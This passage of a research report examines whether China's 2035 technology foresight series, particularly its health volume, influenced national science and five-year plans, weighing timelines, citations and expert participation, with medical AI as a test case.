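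The health volume's forecasts might have held up better. Its experts gave their answers by 2020, when language models existed but few people outside the field used them. A topic such as "software that can discuss symptoms with a patient in ordinary language" would deserve credit even if the person who wrote it did not know how the software would work. A check of the book would therefore need to cover descriptions of what AI would do as well as the names of techniques.

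Later lists are much easier to get right because they can include technologies that already exist. At the end of July 2025, the CAE released a list of nearly 300 technologies that it expected to become centres of AI development over the next five to ten years. China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025) reports that 163 of them were in information engineering, including multimodal large models, which work with images or sound as well as text. OpenAI had released GPT-4, which could interpret images, more than two years earlier.

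## How to tell whether the results shaped national plans

No planning document or Chinese official is confirmed to have credited the CASISD-funded 2035 series with shaping a national plan. This is limited evidence against influence, because Chinese plans usually name other plans, not studies, as their basis, and the government had still not published the plan most relevant to the series more than a year after its likely approval. Any judgement about influence therefore has to rely on how officials organised the drafting, who took part and the order of events.

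### How a study can reach a plan

A ministry can commission background research for a plan, as the science ministry did on 30 September 2019, when it invited outside groups to study questions for its medium- and long-term science and technology plan for 2021–2035. The terms are in Northwest A&F University's *转发科技部《2021—2035年国家中长期科技发展规划面向社会征集研究单位开展重大问题研究公告》的通知* (2019). Each winning group would get about 100,000 yuan, roughly US$14,000 at the time. The ministry would own the results and choose some of the study leaders and their teams to help write the plan. The groups had to sign by 10 November and report by 31 January 2020. That schedule was too short for a national Delphi survey, but a group that had already run one could reuse its results.

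CASISD won two of these commissions, according to *China's Roadmap to Becoming a Science, Technology, and Innovation Great Power* (Cheung, Naughton and Hagt, 2022), a report for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies international conflict. One was about how innovation could support a modern economy and the other about the governance of science and innovation, and neither was for a list of technologies. Most topics in the 2019 catalogue from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, *2021—2035年国家中长期科技发展规划重大问题研究目录*, are policy questions, such as how to fund innovation and motivate young scientists. CASISD's part in preparing the plan is therefore documented, but nothing confirms that its foresight surveys contributed.

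Internal reports are much harder to trace. Tsujino and Yokoo found that the ministry published the results of its early surveys but put its "nationally important technologies" in separate internal documents. Mu also lists "deliverables to policymakers" separately from the books CAS published on its survey towards 2020. Officials may have seen a summary of the health survey long before the book came out, or they may never have seen one.

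Experts can also carry ideas from a survey into a plan. IGCC names several participants in the preparatory research for the 2021–2035 plan, including the computer scientist Wu Zhaohui for AI, the drug designer Chen Kaixian for life and health, and the cancer researcher Zhan Qimin for biology. If the printed health volume lists its experts, as the CAS book on 2020 did, readers could easily check it for these names. A match would show that someone could have passed on the results, but it would not be very surprising, because ministries and academies often consult the same senior scientists.

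Finally, organisers can publish their lists. In Yuan's account of foresight at CASTED, planners receive a list of key technologies and recommendations for major projects, and published reports help guide investment and research more widely. Local foresight projects can also build on the results. A book that came out too late for a national plan could still have influenced a company or a provincial government.

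### Which evidence counts for most

A citation in a national plan would be the best evidence that the studies shaped it, but drafters seem to cite documents that have authority over the plan. The State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016) names the general five-year plan, a national innovation strategy and the previous medium- and long-term science plan as its basis. The outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年（2021－2025年）规划和2035年远景目标纲要*, names a proposal by the Communist Party's Central Committee. An advisory study has no such authority, so drafters may have used it without citing it.

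A statement by the planners is the next best evidence, especially if they name a technology they added or dropped because of a study. More often they state only what a survey is for. The ministry's first surveys were meant to identify technologies "for adoption in" the science plan for 2006–2020 and the 11th Five-Year Plan. Gong and Cheng also say the purpose was to help draw up the long-term plan. A stated purpose shows that the planners wanted the results, but doesn't show whether they followed them.

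The authors' own claims that the studies shaped national plans deserve less weight, because a think tank benefits from appearing influential. But the authors may know about private briefings that outsiders don't. A claim that names a meeting, a document or a changed priority is much more useful than a claim that a study "supported" a plan.

Resemblance between a study's topics and a plan's priorities is the weakest evidence that the study shaped the plan. In March 2021, Dawn's *Blueprint offers peek into future of China's sci-tech* reported that the 14th Five-Year Plan's frontier areas included next-generation AI and gene technology. The health volume also covers AI, but so did many other studies, including the Chinese Academy of Engineering's 2035 survey and its separate project, launched in 2018, that led to *Development Strategy of Emerging Industries (2035)* (2020). A more unusual match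 would be stronger evidence, such as a rare topic or a specific numerical target that appeared first in the study and later in the plan.

### The series and three sets of plans

The medium- and long-term plan for 2021–2035 is the most natural place to look, because it has the same horizon as the series and officials prepared it at about the right time. IGCC gives the main dates:

| Date | Step towards the 2021–2035 plan |
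|---|---|
| August 2018 | CAS sets up eight committees on areas the plan would cover |
| September 2018 | A central government leading group discusses the ministry's proposals |
| March to December 2019 | Main period of strategic research |
| June 2019 | Formal drafting begins |
| October 2019 to end of 2020 | Writing, expert review and approval |
| First half of 2021 | The government very likely approves the plan |
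| July 2022 | The text is still unpublished |

No later publication of the national plan's full text is confirmed. The plan clearly exists, because the transport ministry names it as a basis for its own plan to 2035, available in English as CSET's *Outline of the Medium- to Long-Term Development Plan*. Ministry plans like this one may reveal parts of the national plan, but they can't show which studies its drafters used.

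Officials were keen to publicise the drafting in 2020, as the plan neared completion, but seem to have played it down in 2021. IGCC counted more than 4,000 news items about the plan in the second quarter of 2020 but fewer than 800 in the third quarter of 2021, and suspected that the authorities were reconsidering whether to release it. Wan Jinbo, a CASISD researcher, had written in the *People's Daily* in July 2021 that the plan would come out shortly.

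The health survey could have reached the drafters in time. They cut 50 research directions to 30 topics, which included AI, life and health, and population health. The eight CAS committees were probably the most direct channel, but IGCC doesn't say whether they used any survey. The science ministry, which led the work, could also draw on its own survey. *China Is Upgrading Its National Medium-to Long Term S&T Development Plan*, from the Indian research group CCAS, predicted that the plan would focus on 16 areas highlighted at a meeting on the ministry's sixth national technology forecast.

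The 14th Five-Year Plan is public, so it is easier to compare with the series. But its priorities are as broad as "next-generation AI", while the health volume's 162 topics are much narrower. Even if one of those topics had influenced the drafters, it would be hard to recognise in the final text. It is also unclear whether the health volume had come out by the end of October 2020, when the Party leadership met to settle its proposal for the plan.

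The link to the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, is more doubtful. By 2025 the health volume was five years old, and nearly half the topics in Japan's national survey had changed in less time than that. CASISD's blue book on future industries came out in May 2026, after the plan's period began, so any similarities between the two could have come from the plan. The CAE released its 2040 strategy series earlier, in July 2025. In people.cn's *"Development Strategy Series of China's Engineering Science and Technology 2040" Released* (2025), the academy's president, Li Xiaohong, says its results give "strong support" to national planning. The article does not mention the 15th plan.

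CASISD makes no confirmed claim that the 2035 series shaped any of these plans. The catalogue abstract for the health volume by 中国科学院创新发展研究中心 describes the book as valuable for choosing key technologies, making major decisions about science and setting industrial policy, but it contains no claim that policymakers used the book.

### AI as a test case

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, about three years before the health volume came out. The published book therefore can't have influenced the AI plan. The survey behind it might have, but only if the experts answered early enough and someone passed on the results.

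The survey date is unconfirmed, although other evidence narrows it down. CASISD, which funded the survey, has existed only since January 2016. In June 2017, Mu showed a table of China's national foresight exercises that included no CAS survey towards 2035. This is weak evidence that the survey had not started, because the table also leaves out the CAS project towards 2030 that he describes elsewhere in the same slides.

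The usual delay between survey and publication gives another rough estimate of when the health survey took place. CAS published the results for its first four fields about a year after the survey work. The CAE finished its 2035 survey in 2016 and published the full foresight report in 2019. A delay of one to three years would put the health survey between 2017 and 2019, so it probably took place after the AI plan. The printed volume may give the dates of the survey rounds, which would settle the question.

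Nothing confirms that the 2035 series reused health-care answers from the CAS project towards 2030, but if it did, the order could be different, because some of the experts who gave those answers might have replied before July 2017.

If the survey came later, the AI plan could have affected both the topics and the ratings, because the organisers would have had a good reason to include AI and the experts would have known that it was a national priority. Funding to carry out the plan soon followed. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, a call for projects, asked for an assistant for doctors to be used in at least five top-tier hospitals and ten primary-care centres, and a tumour-imaging system tested on at least 3,000 cases. Experts who rated medical AI highly may have expected to apply for such grants.

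The inclusion of medical AI in the health volume could reflect the 2017 AI plan, progress in the technology itself, or both. The CAS survey towards 2020 already had a subfield for AI and human–machine technology, but it was part of information technology, and none of the eight subfields in biology and medicine was about medical AI.

The CAE's survey had better timing. An and colleagues published the results for information technology in the first issue of a 2017 journal volume, so the State Council could have used them. But none of the final lists named AI. The government made AI a priority anyway, so those lists are unlikely to have driven the decision.

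### Two better-documented cases

Mu claims unusually little influence for the CAS survey towards 2020, which his institute ran. Before 2012, he says, foresight had "no systematic and direct arrangement" for supporting policy on science and innovation. He lists the material given to policymakers, several books and a follow-up project. The only national plan he mentions is the 11th Five-Year Plan, to which individuals contributed through CAS and the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency. He doesn't name any technology that gained or lost priority because of the survey.

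The dates support his account. CAS published its main survey report in January 2006, a month before the government announced the science plan for 2006–2020. Officials may have seen earlier drafts, but work on four of the eight fields was unfinished, so it could not have contributed final results.

Even the ministry's own survey was partly too late for that plan, because work on agriculture, public safety, and population and health began only in autumn 2005. CASTED's survey was better timed for the 13th five-year science plan. It finished in 2015, and the State Council issued the plan in July 2016. CASTED also designed the survey specifically for that plan, so it is more likely to have influenced the plan than either of the CAS studies.

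The CAE makes a broader claim. *Vision-Driven Research on China's Engineering Science and Technology Development Strategy to 2040* (2024), by its project team, says that the studies towards 2030 and 2035 gave advisory support to the 13th and 14th five-year science plans. It also mentions the 2021–2035 plan and the "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" major projects, which include the AI projects described above.

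The 2035 survey can't have contributed much to the 13th science plan, because its second round took place only weeks before the plan came out. The earlier 2030 study is a more plausible source of support. The 2035 survey could much more easily have informed the 14th science plan and the 2021–2035 plan, since the CAE published its 2035 reports in 2019. But the team gives no example of a recommendation that planners adopted, so the claim that its work supported these plans is hard to check.

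The academy's studies may have had more influence on research grants than on national plans. The academy's partner, the National Natural Science Foundation, can use the findings in its funding decisions without persuading another ministry. At the launch of the 2040 series, the foundation's director, Dou Xiankang, said the work had identified priorities for basic research. Comparing those priorities with the foundation's later calls for proposals could test whether it acted on them.

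### Whether foresight steers plans or ratifies them

Li, Chen and Kou (2017) reviewed academic work, government practice and policy uses in *Technology foresight in China*, partly through interviews with experts. They concluded that China widely uses foresight in planning for science and innovation but still has to improve how it does so. This fits the cases above, where planners often had surveys available but the surveys' effect on particular decisions is hard to find.

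Foresight surveys could steer national plans because planners have real choices to make. Someone had to cut 50 research directions to 30 for the 2021–2035 plan. A survey could help by showing that a technology was further away than officials thought, or that it was held back more by a shortage of trained staff than by a lack of money. Surveys are most likely to influence the details of a plan. For example, officials may already have decided to support AI but still need advice on which medical uses to fund first.

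The surveys may ratify priorities the government has already set, because experts know what it wants and often depend on it for funding. The satellite network's rise in the CAE survey fits this pattern, since it came after the state had launched related projects. Past priorities can also return as new expert advice when organisers reuse topics from earlier official surveys. A survey that ratifies existing priorities can still help ministries and companies coordinate, but it provides little independent evidence that the government chose well.

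The health volume more likely ratified AI as a broad national priority than helped make it one, because the State Council had probably made that choice before the survey. The volume may still have influenced narrower decisions. The best public test would be to compare its AI topics with later calls for projects, which set much more specific goals than five-year plans. A distinctive target that appeared first in the survey and then in a call would be far stronger evidence of influence than the word "AI" appearing in both.
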